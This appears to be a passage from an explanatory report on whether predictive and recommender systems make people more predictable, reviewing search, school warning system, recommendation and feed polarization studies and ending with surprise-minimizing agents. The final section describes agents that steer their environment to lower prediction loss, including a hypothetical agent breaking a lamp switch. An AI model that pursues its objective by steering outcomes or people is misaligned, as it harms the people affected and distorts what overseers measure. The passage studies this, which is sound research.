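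When the extension swapped the first two Google results, the original first result's share of clicks fell from 43 to 24 percent. Swapping the first and third results lowered that share by 27 percentage points. So if the data record only whether someone clicks on the result Google ranked first, P is at least about 0.27.

On searches where Google displayed a shopping box, the box cut clicks on the first result by 23 percent. The box, ads and moving the result down one place together cut clicks by 66 percent. These searches made up only 3.2 percent of the data.

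The participants weren't a representative sample of search users. But the European Commission reported a similar effect for a two-place demotion in the United Kingdom when it fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favoring Google's shopping service. The effect on Bing seemed even larger, though this estimate is based on only about 600 searches.

In every arrangement, the result at the top got the most clicks on average. A search engine that judged its ranking only by clicks could therefore find support for several different orders, which is why Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all of them as close to performatively stable. Google's order still seemed to reflect relevance better than the others, because its first result got more clicks when shown at the top than its second or third result did when shown there.

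### Why more clicks don't mean a lower prediction loss

In the ad estimate, moving an ad to the top raises the click rate from about 2.3 to 2.8 percent, which suggests that clicks become harder to predict. If every impression had the same chance of a click, the irreducible uncertainty under squared loss would rise from 0.0227 to 0.0273, or by a fifth.

Moving Google's top result down, by contrast, lowers the uncertainty about that result. With the same simplification, the uncertainty falls from 0.245 to 0.182 when the result's click rate drops from 43 to 24 percent. But if the result that took its place rose from 24 to 43 percent, the total uncertainty about the two results would not change, even though almost a fifth of the clicks had moved.

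Average click rates also hide differences between searches. If people always click on the top result in 43 percent of searches, such as those for a particular company's website, and never in the rest, a model that can tell the two kinds of search apart has a loss of zero instead of 0.245. To calculate a steering gain, the researchers would have needed the search engine's forecast for each search under each arrangement, which the extension couldn't record.

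A newer test has the same limitation. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes giving different predictions to different groups and checking whether their outcome distributions differ. It calculates how many predictions the test needs under various assumptions, and finds cases where too few are available to detect an influence. Detecting an influence also doesn't show whether it lowers the loss.

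### An early warning system in Wisconsin

Predictions may have much less influence when other people have to act on them. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department used its Dropout Early Warning System to estimate each middle school student's chance of graduating on time. The system labeled every student low, moderate or high risk, and the department recommended that schools look at high-risk students first. A high-risk label was therefore supposed to be self-negating, because students who received one should get more help and become more likely to graduate.

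*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton et al., 2023) evaluated the system using data on about 215,000 students. The system had an AUC of 0.80, and its risk labels distinguished students fairly well. Nearly 97 percent of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70 percent of high-risk students.

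To measure the effect of the labels, the researchers compared students with scores just above or below a cutoff, who should have been similar except for their labels. Among 1,888 students near the cutoff for high risk, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). Labeling students moderate-risk instead of low-risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

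The study thus leaves open whether the labels had any effect. The estimate for the high-risk label is ten times the ad effect in percentage points, and its interval includes effects that would matter a great deal to students. The estimate also covers only students near the cutoff, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year.

One plausible reason for a weak effect is that a label helps a student only if her school acts on it. About two-thirds of districts used the system regularly, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and didn't systematically record what they did. A search engine, by contrast, acts on its own predictions by rearranging the page. Warning systems also seem to have had limited effects elsewhere. In a randomized trial of 73 schools in three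 Midwestern states, a similar system slightly reduced chronic absenteeism after a year but had no detectable effect on the other outcomes.

The scores in Wisconsin were also consistently too low. For example, about 80 percent of white students with a score of about 35 percent graduated. Successful help could in principle produce such a gap, but the labels probably explain little of this one, because it is much larger than the top of the confidence interval.

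Perdomo, Britton and colleagues also question how much the individual predictions added. Students' chances of graduating depended heavily on their schools and districts, and five schools accounted for 10 percent of the state's dropouts. Adding individual data such as test scores to school and district data made the forecasts only slightly more accurate. The researchers argue that schools could have targeted help just as well without the individual data.

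### Comparing both gains in the same units

None of these studies measures steering and accuracy gains in the same units on a deployed system. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) makes a related comparison in simulations. It divides the loss of a model trained without accounting for people's reactions by the loss of one that accounts for them, for various strengths of reaction. One dataset is partly synthetic and the other comes from Taiwan, but for both, the researchers chose how hard it is for people to change each feature. The ratio shows what a firm could gain if those changes were as hard as the researchers assumed.

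The Wisconsin figures allow a rough comparison for a real system. The system labeled about 11 percent of students high-risk, 6 percent moderate-risk and 83 percent low-risk. If we round the groups' graduation rates to 70, 83 and 97 percent, forecasting the overall average for every student would give a squared loss of about 0.0635, and forecasting each group's own rate would give about 0.0557. Using the labels therefore lowers the loss by about 0.008.

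Suppose the high-risk label raised the graduation rate of the students who received it by 4.8 points, from 65.2 to 70 percent. Their irreducible uncertainty would have fallen from 0.227 to 0.210, lowering the average for all students by about 0.002. At the two ends of the confidence interval, the average would have risen by 0.001 or fallen by 0.004. On these assumptions, the labels reduced the loss more by identifying students at risk than by changing their chances of graduating.

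This calculation applies an effect measured near one cutoff to all high-risk students, many of whom were far below it. The department also trained its models on data from past students, and a system chosen for its loss after deployment might achieve a larger steering gain.

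## Do recommendation algorithms make people's choices more alike?

Recommendations can broaden each person's choices while narrowing those of the group. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) explains this with an example of four people who each listen to a different podcast, A, B, C or D. After a streaming service starts recommending podcasts, all four divide their listening equally between A and B. Each person now hears two podcasts instead of one, but the group as a whole hears two instead of four. The example does not address whether the listeners also became easier to predict.

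### Overlap, diversity and concentration

Researchers often use the Jaccard index to measure how alike two people's choices are. It is the number of items both people chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose, so it ranges from 0 if they chose no items in common to 1 if they chose exactly the same items.

Shannon entropy is a common measure of the diversity of one person's choices. It is 0 if she always picks the same item and rises as she spreads her choices over more items. Many studies measure the concentration of total consumption with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items are equally popular and close to 1 if one item out of many gets all the consumption.

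Shannon entropy is the lowest expected log loss that any model can achieve. If a person's next choice follows the same proportions as her past ones, a model that uses those proportions has an expected loss equal to their entropy. A pooled model can only use the proportions for the whole group. The table shows these measures for the four listeners.

| Listening | Average overlap | Entropy within a person | Concentration | Pooled log loss |
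|---|---|---|---|---|
| One podcast each, all different | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Everyone hears A and B | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Everyone hears all four | 1 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Everyone hears only A | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

When everyone moves to A and B, the pooled model's loss halves. A model that used each person's habits predicted everyone perfectly before the move, but now its loss is 0.69. If everyone instead listens to all four podcasts, their choices become identical, but neither model's loss falls. *Understanding Diversity in Session-Based Recommendation* (2022) mentions a similar case, in which a system recommends the same varied list to everybody.

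Overlap can also grow simply because people choose more items. If two people each pick 10 of 100 films at random, they will have about one film in common, for a Jaccard index of about 0.05. If they each pick 50, still at random, the index is about 0.33.

### Retraining on recommended choices

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates 100 people who each pick one new item per round from a growing catalog. Their tastes never change, but they favor items near the top of the list they receive. The paper compares popularity lists, random lists and three kinds of personalized recommendations, based on the items' attributes, friends' choices, or patterns in everyone's past choices.

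People with similar tastes should choose some of the same items, so the benchmark was an ideal system that ranked items by how much each person would actually enjoy them. When the researchers trained the other systems only once, after 50 rounds, the overlap between each person and her closest match rose slightly above the benchmark and then returned to it. When they retrained the systems every round on choices influenced by earlier recommendations, overlap rose above the benchmark for every system except the random one, and kept growing. People didn't enjoy their choices more as a result. Those who benefited least from the recommendations generally had the most excess overlap.

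Randomly paired people's choices also became more alike than under the ideal system. Popularity lists had the largest effect and recommendations based on attributes the smallest. The system based on everyone's past choices produced about as much overlap between closest matches as the attribute-based one, but it concentrated consumption on fewer items.

Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, rebuilt this simulation from the published description, without the original code. They ran 400 trials per system instead of the original 10 and found the same broad pattern, though not identical results. A programming error therefore probably doesn't explain the original finding. But both simulations make the same main assumptions, including that users have fixed tastes and prefer items near the top of the list, so their agreement isn't evidence that real users behave this way.

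Chaney and colleagues don't report prediction loss, and it is hard to infer from how much people's choices overlap. Suppose a platform gives each person a different random list, and everyone takes the item at the top. The platform could predict every choice, but people's choices would be no more alike than if they had chosen at random. Chaney and colleagues also warn that when people's choices were influenced by recommendations, accuracy tests on those choices favor systems similar to the one that made the recommendations.

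### How alike would informed people be?

People may choose different things partly because they don't know what is available or good. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, simulated users who each consume 20 of 200 items without knowing how much they will enjoy them. An item's value depends partly on personal taste and is partly the same for everyone. Users who try an item also learn something about similar ones.

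Suppose a user values a film 0.5 more than she expected, and the correlation between the values of the most similar films is 0.5. She then raises her estimate by 0.25 for those films and by 0.125 for films one step less similar, so she will tend to pick another film of the same kind. If the film disappoints her, she lowers her estimates but becomes more certain about similar films, so she may still choose them if she is cautious enough. As a result, users' choices narrowed over time when they had no recommendations.

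The simulated recommender had access to the common part of each item's value and combined it with the user's own beliefs. This led users to explore more widely, but it also pointed them toward the same items. Overlap between users was highest with recommendations, lowest without them, and in between when users knew the true value of every item.

When people's tastes have a lot in common, informed users would make somewhat more similar choices. In this model, users' choices were less alike than informed users' choices without recommendations, and more alike with them. A study that only compares overlap before and after a recommender is introduced can't show whether people have moved toward the informed level of similarity or past it.

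Some experimental evidence supports the idea that recommendations work by informing people. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, that asked users what they expected of films they hadn't seen. Recommending a film increased how often users watched it by more than awareness of the film could explain. Recommendations also reduced users' uncertainty about the films they were most unsure about. This doesn't show that the site became less uncertain about its users, since a person who has learned more about many films might become harder to predict.

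### One dataset, opposite effects

In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) started with the real Amazon purchases of 2,191 people in 1,561 product categories. They then simulated two more years of purchases, retraining each recommender every month. They varied the adoption rate, which is the share of purchases that came from the recommender's list of 20 items. The remaining purchases followed a choice model that mixed popular items, items the person had bought before and unfamiliar ones.

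The effect on similarity depended on the recommender. With LightGCN, which infers tastes from a network of shoppers and purchases, the average overlap between people's purchases more than doubled when they bought only recommended items. By then it was recommending only the 20 most popular items. With NeuMF, a neural network, overlap fell by up to a third. Both systems led each person to spread purchases more evenly across the items she bought.

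NeuMF was also the most accurate recommender in the comparison. For 67 percent of users, at least one of its top ten recommendations matched a purchase in the test data, compared with 60 percent for LightGCN. So the better predictor made people less alike in this case. But Barlacchi and colleagues report only one set of accuracy figures for each system and don't track how accuracy changed over the two simulated years.

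At full adoption, every purchase comes from a list of 20 items, and the platform knows both the list and the probability of each item on it. The log loss of its best forecast is therefore at most the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3.0. This limit is the same whether everyone gets the same list, as with LightGCN, or people get different lists, as with NeuMF. A forecaster who couldn't see the lists would find LightGCN's shoppers easier to predict, since they all buy from the same few categories.

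How much a recommender makes users alike also depends on the data. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) compares simulations based on data from Amazon and from the music service Last.fm. On the Amazon data, the systems that concentrated demand also made users much more alike. On the Last.fm data, going from no adoption to full adoption raised the overlap between users' choices by at most about 15 percent, and one system slightly reduced it. Last.fm has a larger and more fragmented catalog, so its users had less in common to begin with.

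### The Spotify podcast experiment

Holtz and colleagues analyzed a randomized experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on the service. From April 18 to May 2, 2019, the app showed each of them a row of ten podcasts. The control group saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same gender, age group and country. For the treatment group, a neural network chose the podcasts based on each person's music listening and demographics.

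Personalization increased podcast streams by 29 percent. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, listening was less varied in the treatment group, where average entropy across podcast categories was 11.5 percent lower. But listeners became less like one another, as a measure of how far each person's mix of categories was from the average mix rose by 6 percent. Streams were also spread more evenly across the top 1,000 podcasts, whose Gini coefficient fell from 0.69 to 0.64.

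This resembles the earlier example of two groups of news readers who become less alike. If we treat entropy as a prediction loss, a model given each listener's habits would have a log loss about 0.07 lower in the treatment group. A model without information about who was listening would probably predict the next podcast less accurately there, because streams were spread more evenly.

But the entropy figures are a poor guide to how predictable these people had become. Those who streamed podcasts only because of the personalized row streamed about 1.5 podcasts on average. Someone who streams one podcast with a single category tag has an entropy of zero, however varied her next ten choices would be. If the podcast has four tags, her entropy is 1.39, because the researchers divided each stream equally among the tags. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the difference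 comes from podcasts with fewer tags. Personalization also changed who streamed at all, so the two groups of listeners weren't strictly comparable. For people who would have streamed a podcast in either condition, the researchers estimated a similar fall of 0.07, but this estimate relies on further assumptions.

The effects also shrank quickly or disappeared after the experiment, in data that run to mid-July. Spotify first removed the row and then gave everyone the personalized version in late May, so both groups were receiving the same recommendations by then. The two weeks of personalization apparently did little to change what people listened to later, but the experiment can't show what years of it would do.

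### Why other experiments disagree

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) reports a randomized experiment at a large North American retailer, with about 1.1 million users and 82,000 products. Some customers saw products that other buyers or viewers of the same item had also bought or viewed, while others saw no recommendations. The recommendations left the diversity of each customer's purchases unchanged or increased it, but they concentrated total sales on fewer products. Fleder and Hosanagar had described this combination in a 2009 theoretical analysis, *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*. In the experiment, recommendations based on purchases had a larger effect than those based on views.

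Holtz and colleagues suggest that the two experiments disagree partly because their Spotify experiment measured categories of content, while earlier work measured sales of individual products. That can't be the whole explanation, since streams of individual podcasts also became less concentrated on Spotify. The difference in control groups may matter more. Lee and Hosanagar compared recommendations with no recommendations, whereas Spotify compared personalized recommendations with popular ones. Replacing a list of hits with a personalized list is likely to make people's choices more varied, even if any list would make them more alike than browsing without one.

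Two other experiments fit this explanation. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) describes a test at the furniture retailer Wayfair, which gave 95 percent of customers personalized recommendations and the rest popular products. Personalization made total sales more diverse. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users that tested improvements to an existing recommender. Better recommendations shifted viewing from the biggest hits toward moderately popular titles, but had little effect on the most obscure ones. All of the researchers on the Netflix study worked for the company.

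The explanation doesn't cover every case. Pappalardo and colleagues also describe an experiment at an online music store in which most recommenders made sales more diverse than they were without recommendations. In a later experiment by the same team, one common method reduced diversity and most of the others had no effect.

When sales become more concentrated, as in Lee and Hosanagar's experiment, a model without data about the customer can more easily predict the next purchase. But if each customer also buys a wider range of products, a personalized model may predict no better than before, or even worse, so concentration alone doesn't show how predictable customers are. The retailer could find that out by comparing the losses of models trained separately on each group, as described earlier.

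### Following users over time

Platforms also have years of data on people who use recommendations to different degrees. Nguyen and colleagues compared MovieLens users who tended to follow recommendations with users who ignored them. According to Pappalardo and colleagues, both groups watched a narrower range of films over time, but the range narrowed less for those who followed recommendations. Ge and colleagues used the same approach on data from the shopping site Taobao, but found that users who followed recommendations were shown a less diverse selection of products, and that the gap widened over time. Their clicks also became increasingly clustered.

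In both studies, people chose whether to follow recommendations. Users who enjoy exploring might follow more of them on a film site and fewer on a shopping site, so the recommendations may not have caused the difference between the groups.

To reduce this problem, Hosanagar and colleagues matched people who signed up for personalized recommendations at an online music store with similar people who didn't. After receiving recommendations, people bought more songs, and the mix of songs they bought became more similar. Buying more is enough to increase overlap, as the example of randomly chosen films shows, so only the change in the mix suggests that their purchases became more alike in kind. That change doesn't show whether anyone's next purchase became easier to predict.

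### Writing with generative AI

These results don't show whether generative AI makes people's writing or ideas more alike, because a recommender selects from existing items, while a writing assistant helps create new ones.

A writing assistant can make people's writing easier to predict with or without making it more alike. Suppose a writer is about to use a word that the assistant's language model gives a probability of 10 percent, which would mean a log loss of 2.3. If she instead accepts a suggested word that the model gives a probability of 60 percent, the loss is 0.5. If the assistant suggests the same word to everyone, people's writing also becomes more alike. But an assistant that imitates each writer's style could make everyone's writing more predictable while preserving the differences between writers.

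An experiment could test both effects by giving the assistant to a random half of a group of writers working on the same task. The researchers would compare how similar the texts are within each half, and how well a separate language model predicts them. Using the assistant's own model could be misleading, because that model would give a high probability to its own suggestions even if the texts were no easier for other models or people to predict.

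## Do recommendation algorithms make people more polarized?

Suppose a liberal user's feed fills up with posts by other liberals. Her opinions and her feelings about conservatives may stay the same, or she may come to dislike conservatives without changing her mind about taxes or immigration. Researchers call both the change in her feed and the change in her feelings "polarization", and Pappalardo and colleagues note that the literature contains at least twelve definitions of the word.

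This section treats exposure, opinions and hostility as separate kinds of polarization. Exposure is polarized when people mostly see content from their own side, and opinions polarize when people's positions move toward opposite extremes. Political scientists call hostility toward the other side affective polarization, and often measure it by asking people how warmly they feel toward the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees.

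### What feeds show people

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) examined what American adults saw on Facebook in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4 percent of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7 percent from those with the opposite leaning. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from their own side. But most of this content was not about politics. Explicitly political posts made up 6.9 percent of the median user's feed, and news made up 6.7 percent.

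These figures don't show what the algorithm contributed, because people choose their own friends and groups. To separate the algorithm's effect from those choices, researchers compare an algorithmic feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, made this comparison for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, then asked the person about each tweet. The tweets the algorithm selected were more partisan and more hostile toward the reader's opponents or allies, both by 0.24 standard deviations. They also made readers feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations,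 and slightly better about their own.

When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones in the study, users rated the political tweets the algorithm chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues then used these answers to rerank each person's tweets, about 20 in all. The resulting feed was less hostile than the algorithm's, almost entirely because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. A feed based on what people say they want could therefore be less hostile overall but more one-sided.

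The audit is good evidence that Twitter's algorithm promoted more hostile content than people's choice of accounts to follow would explain. It is much weaker evidence about lasting attitudes, because users reported their feelings right after reading each tweet.

### Three months on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside academics on experiments that changed people's feeds for much longer. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users saw different political content and engaged less with the platforms, but neither the polarization of their opinions nor their hostility changed significantly. The study was large enough to detect a change in hostility of about 0.03 standard deviations.

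In a three-month experiment with 23,377 users, Nyhan and colleagues kept Facebook's algorithm but made it rank content from like-minded sources lower. Like-minded sources made up 36.2 percent of content in the treatment group, compared with 53.7 percent in the control group. Most of the replacement content came from sources without a clear leaning, so the share from the other side was only modestly higher than in the control group, at 27.9 percent compared with 20.7 percent.

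Nyhan and colleagues measured eight political outcomes after the election, including hostility and the extremity of people's views. None changed significantly, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. They say they can rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any outcome. They also tested 272 effects in subgroups, such as people with more extreme views, and none was significant.

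People partly compensated for the change. They saw fewer posts from like-minded sources but were more likely to react to, comment on or share the ones they did see.

Some researchers worry about studies conducted in partnership with the platform they examine. In the Meta studies, the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and the company couldn't block publication. But the partnership covered only Meta's platforms during one election, and Facebook had already reduced the partisan content in circulation before the experiments began.

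### Twenty-three minutes of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested the claim that video recommendations lead people into "filter bubbles" of agreeable content or "rabbit holes" of increasingly extreme content. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they changed the recommendations on a YouTube-like website with real videos to create these conditions. The effects on participants' political views were limited.

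According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before the researchers surveyed their views. The experiments therefore count against the idea that a single session of slanted recommendations radicalizes many people, but they provide little evidence about the effects of years of viewing. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) acknowledged in an earlier version of the work, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, that academic experiments face practical limits on how small an effect they can detect.

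### Changing how much hostility people see

The Facebook experiment changed which political side the content came from but hardly changed how hostile the content was. Posts that Facebook's classifier labeled uncivil fell only from 3.15 to 2.81 percent of what people saw.

For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter). A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The extension moved posts with at least four of these features down the feed for one treatment group and inserted extra posts of this kind for another.

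The study ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. The extension left their feeds unchanged for three days, then altered them for a week. One group saw 91 percent less hostile content than its control group and afterward felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Another group saw 23 percent more hostile content and felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79).

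If people's answers had a standard deviation of 20 degrees, these effects would be a little over 0.1 standard deviations. The Facebook experiments would easily have detected changes of that size, so their larger samples don't explain why they found none. A more likely explanation is that the experiments changed the amount of hostile content much less. A researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain similarly concludes that changing the ideological mix often does little, while targeting hostility has a measurable effect. But both confidence intervals in the X study come close to zero, and the participants had unusually political feeds in an election summer.

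Results for exposure to the other side are less consistent. *Social Media and Polarization Slides* (2024) reports a Facebook experiment in which news that went against people's views made them less hostile, although the news outlets' slant had no detectable effect on political opinions. The review *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* describes a Twitter experiment in which posts by opinion leaders from the opposing party increased polarization. Opposing content can be a measured article or an insulting post, so its share of a feed is probably a poor guide to its effect.

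### Turning an algorithm on and turning it off

The Facebook and Instagram experiments removed the algorithm, or weakened one part of it, for existing users. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested what happens when people start using an algorithmic feed. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and paid them to stick to it. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

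Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm made people's views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 41 percent of those who switched expressed negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed changed views by only 0.02 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant even though the group that started on the algorithm was three times as large. Neither switch had a detectable effect on hostility or party identification.

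A shift to the right doesn't necessarily polarize people, because if everyone moved equally far, they would disagree as much as before. In this study, Republicans and independents seem to have moved while Democrats mostly didn't, which would widen the gap between Democrats and the other two groups. But Gauthier and colleagues say their sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

The researchers think the asymmetry arose because the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed users more posts by conservatives and political activists and far fewer by news organizations. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. If they had then used the chronological feed, the share of posts they saw from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. Turning off the algorithm doesn't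 undo these choices, because the chronological feed still shows posts from everyone a person follows.

If the same thing happens on other platforms, a chronological feed is a misleading baseline for people who have used an algorithm for years, because it would still reflect some of the algorithm's past influence. Comparing it with the algorithmic feed would understate the algorithm's total effect. Milli and colleagues' audit has this problem too.

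The asymmetry could also come from differences between the people in the two groups. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more likely to have a college degree. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but the groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how much control people want over what they see.

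Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the accounts people keep following may also explain why leaving a platform can have political effects when switching to a chronological feed does not. They cite a 2018 experiment in which people stopped using Facebook and became less polarized. But that result depends heavily on what counts as polarization. The experiment's index included a question about which party's point of view recent news had helped people understand, which is closer to a measure of exposure. Without that question, the effect was about half as large and no longer clearly significant. Neither of the two measures of hostility changed significantly.

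### Could short experiments miss a large effect?

Hostility between American partisans grew by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, an average of less than 0.007 every three months. Nyhan and colleagues' experiment couldn't reliably detect effects on hostility smaller than 0.019 standard deviations, so even if their intervention had stopped this growth for three months, they would probably have missed the effect. A null result from such an experiment therefore rules out large effects that appear or fade quickly, but not one that builds up over decades.

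Projecting short-term effects forward is risky too. Piccardi and colleagues compare their one-week effects to about three years of the national trend. But if extra hostile posts kept lowering warmth by 2.48 degrees a week, a person who started at 30 degrees would reach zero in about three months. The effect must level off, and it may fade once the feed returns to normal. The last survey was the day after the experiment ended, so the study didn't measure how long the change lasted.

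Experiments on individuals can also miss effects that reach everyone at once. Suppose politicians learn that an algorithm rewards angry posts, so they write more of them. People with chronological feeds see the angrier posts too, so comparing them with people who have algorithmic feeds leaves out this part of the effect. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that the choices of people in the treatment group can also influence people in the control group.

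Two newer studies try to measure such effects. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) combines simulations with experiments in which hundreds of participants used rankings that changed in response to their activity. It finds that rewarding engagement and personalizing the rankings made extremism and polarization worse. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates how a chronological feed would change a whole online debate. It finds that the debate would consistently become less segregated, an effect that measures of individual attitudes don't capture.

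Both results are plausible, but neither fills the gap left by the field experiments. The first comes from an artificial setting. The second is about how separated the two sides of a debate are, and they could become less separated without changing their opinions or disliking each other less.

Historical evidence also suggests that the effect isn't very large. Hostility in the United States had been growing for about 20 years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012, polarization grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet and social media. Other countries adopted the same platforms without a consistent rise in hostility. Feed algorithms therefore seem unlikely to be the main cause of hostility between American partisans, though they could have made it noticeably worse since the 2010s. Nyhan and colleagues found no difference in effects between long-standing and newer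 Facebook users, but they agree that their design can't measure the cumulative effect of years of use.

### Does polarization make people easier to predict?

None of these studies reports how well a platform could predict its users before and after they became more polarized. They do show how a feed could promote hostile content even if it gained nothing from steering people toward predictable behavior.

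In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as whether a user would reply or retweet, and used these predictions to rank the tweets. Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of replying to an angry post and a 2 percent chance of replying to a calm one, and the platform predicts both chances exactly. A feed that ranks posts by expected replies puts the angry post first. The prediction's expected squared loss is 0.09 for the angry post and about 0.02 for the calm one, so a feed designed to minimize prediction loss would show the calm post instead.

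As with clicks, making a rare response more common also makes it harder to predict. If angry posts make the user more hostile and raise her chance of replying to them to 20 percent, the platform gets more replies, but the prediction loss on those posts rises to 0.16.

In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, for example, users who saw extra hostile posts marked 5.46 percent of posts as favorites, compared with 4.48 percent in the control group. The difference wasn't statistically significant. If it were real, and every post within each group had the same chance of becoming a favorite, the irreducible uncertainty would have risen from 0.043 to 0.052.

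Hostile posts also got no more engagement than other political posts in that study. But political posts got more engagement than non-political ones, so an algorithm that promotes political posts for their engagement would promote hostile ones too.

The opinion changes on X don't clearly make people easier to predict either. A pooled model makes the same forecast for everyone, and its squared loss rises from 0.22 to 0.24 when the share of people with negative views of Zelensky rises from 33 to 41 percent. A model that knew each person's party might do better or worse than before. If people who already leaned toward a negative view became surer of it, their answers would be easier to predict, but if people who had mostly held a positive view switched to a negative one, theirs would be harder to predict.

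Polarization can also make a person more predictable without increasing engagement. Suppose half of the political posts a user sees attack the other side. At first, she replies to 10 percent of all political posts, whatever they contain, so the expected loss is 0.09. Later, she replies to 20 percent of the attacks and none of the other posts. She replies as often as before, but the average loss falls to 0.08 for a model that can recognize an attack. This change would benefit a system graded on prediction but not one that maximized replies.

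A platform could find out which of these happens by running an experiment like Piccardi and colleagues' and comparing the losses of models trained separately on each group, as described earlier. It would first have to show both groups the same new posts in the same order, because some posts are easier to predict than others. It would also have to repeat the test some weeks later, because an effect that vanished within days would do little to lower prediction loss in the long run.

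## What do agents do when they are rewarded for low surprise?

Social media feeds rank posts for engagement, so experiments on them can't show what a system would do if its goal were predictability. In a simulation, researchers can choose the goal. Krueger and colleagues' learners came to steer outcomes only under some kinds of training, but researchers can also reward an agent directly for ending up in predictable situations.

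In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents for low surprise, meaning low log loss. The method's name is short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning".

### Rewarding familiar states

A SMiRL agent keeps a density model, which estimates how common each state has been so far in the current game. Each step of the game goes as follows:

1. The agent acts and observes the new state.
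2. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability that the density model gave to that state.
3. It adds the state to its record and refits the density model.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent to raise its total reward over the game. The agent also receives the density model's current parameters as input, so it can learn how its actions change which states count as familiar.

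In Tetris, the density model tracks how often each cell of a small board has been filled. If a cell has been empty 90 percent of the time, finding it empty again adds 0.11 to the agent's surprise, and finding it filled adds 2.30. A cell that has been filled half of the time adds 0.69 either way. The agent's surprise is therefore lowest when most cells rarely change, and clearing rows helps keep them that way.

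As in earlier sections, the expected loss consists of forecast error and irreducible uncertainty. An agent can reduce the forecast error by refitting its density model (learning), and it can reduce the irreducible uncertainty by choosing actions that lead to less varied states (steering).

But SMiRL's density model ignores the order of events. Suppose a lamp switches on and off at every step. A forecaster that noticed the pattern would have a loss of zero, but the density model gives each state a probability of one half, so its loss stays at 0.69. A SMiRL agent could therefore lower its loss by breaking the switch, even though the lamp was already perfectly predictable.

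### Tetris, fireballs and a cliff

Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL with two methods that reward novelty (ICM and RND) and with an "oracle" trained on the game's real objective. In Tetris, SMiRL learned to play almost perfectly and matched the oracle, while the novelty-rewarded agents built more and more varied piles of blocks and got worse over time. In two scenarios from the video game Doom, SMiRL learned to dodge fireballs. In a task where a simulated humanoid starts out sliding toward a cliff, SMiRL learned to brace at the edge, while the novelty-rewarded agents jumped off.

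These environments are unstable, meaning that states become more varied unless the agent acts to prevent it. Berseth and colleagues measured this by comparing the entropy of the states that different agents visited. The table shows some of their estimates, which are comparable only within a row.

| Game | Novelty seeker (RND) | Random actions | SMiRL |
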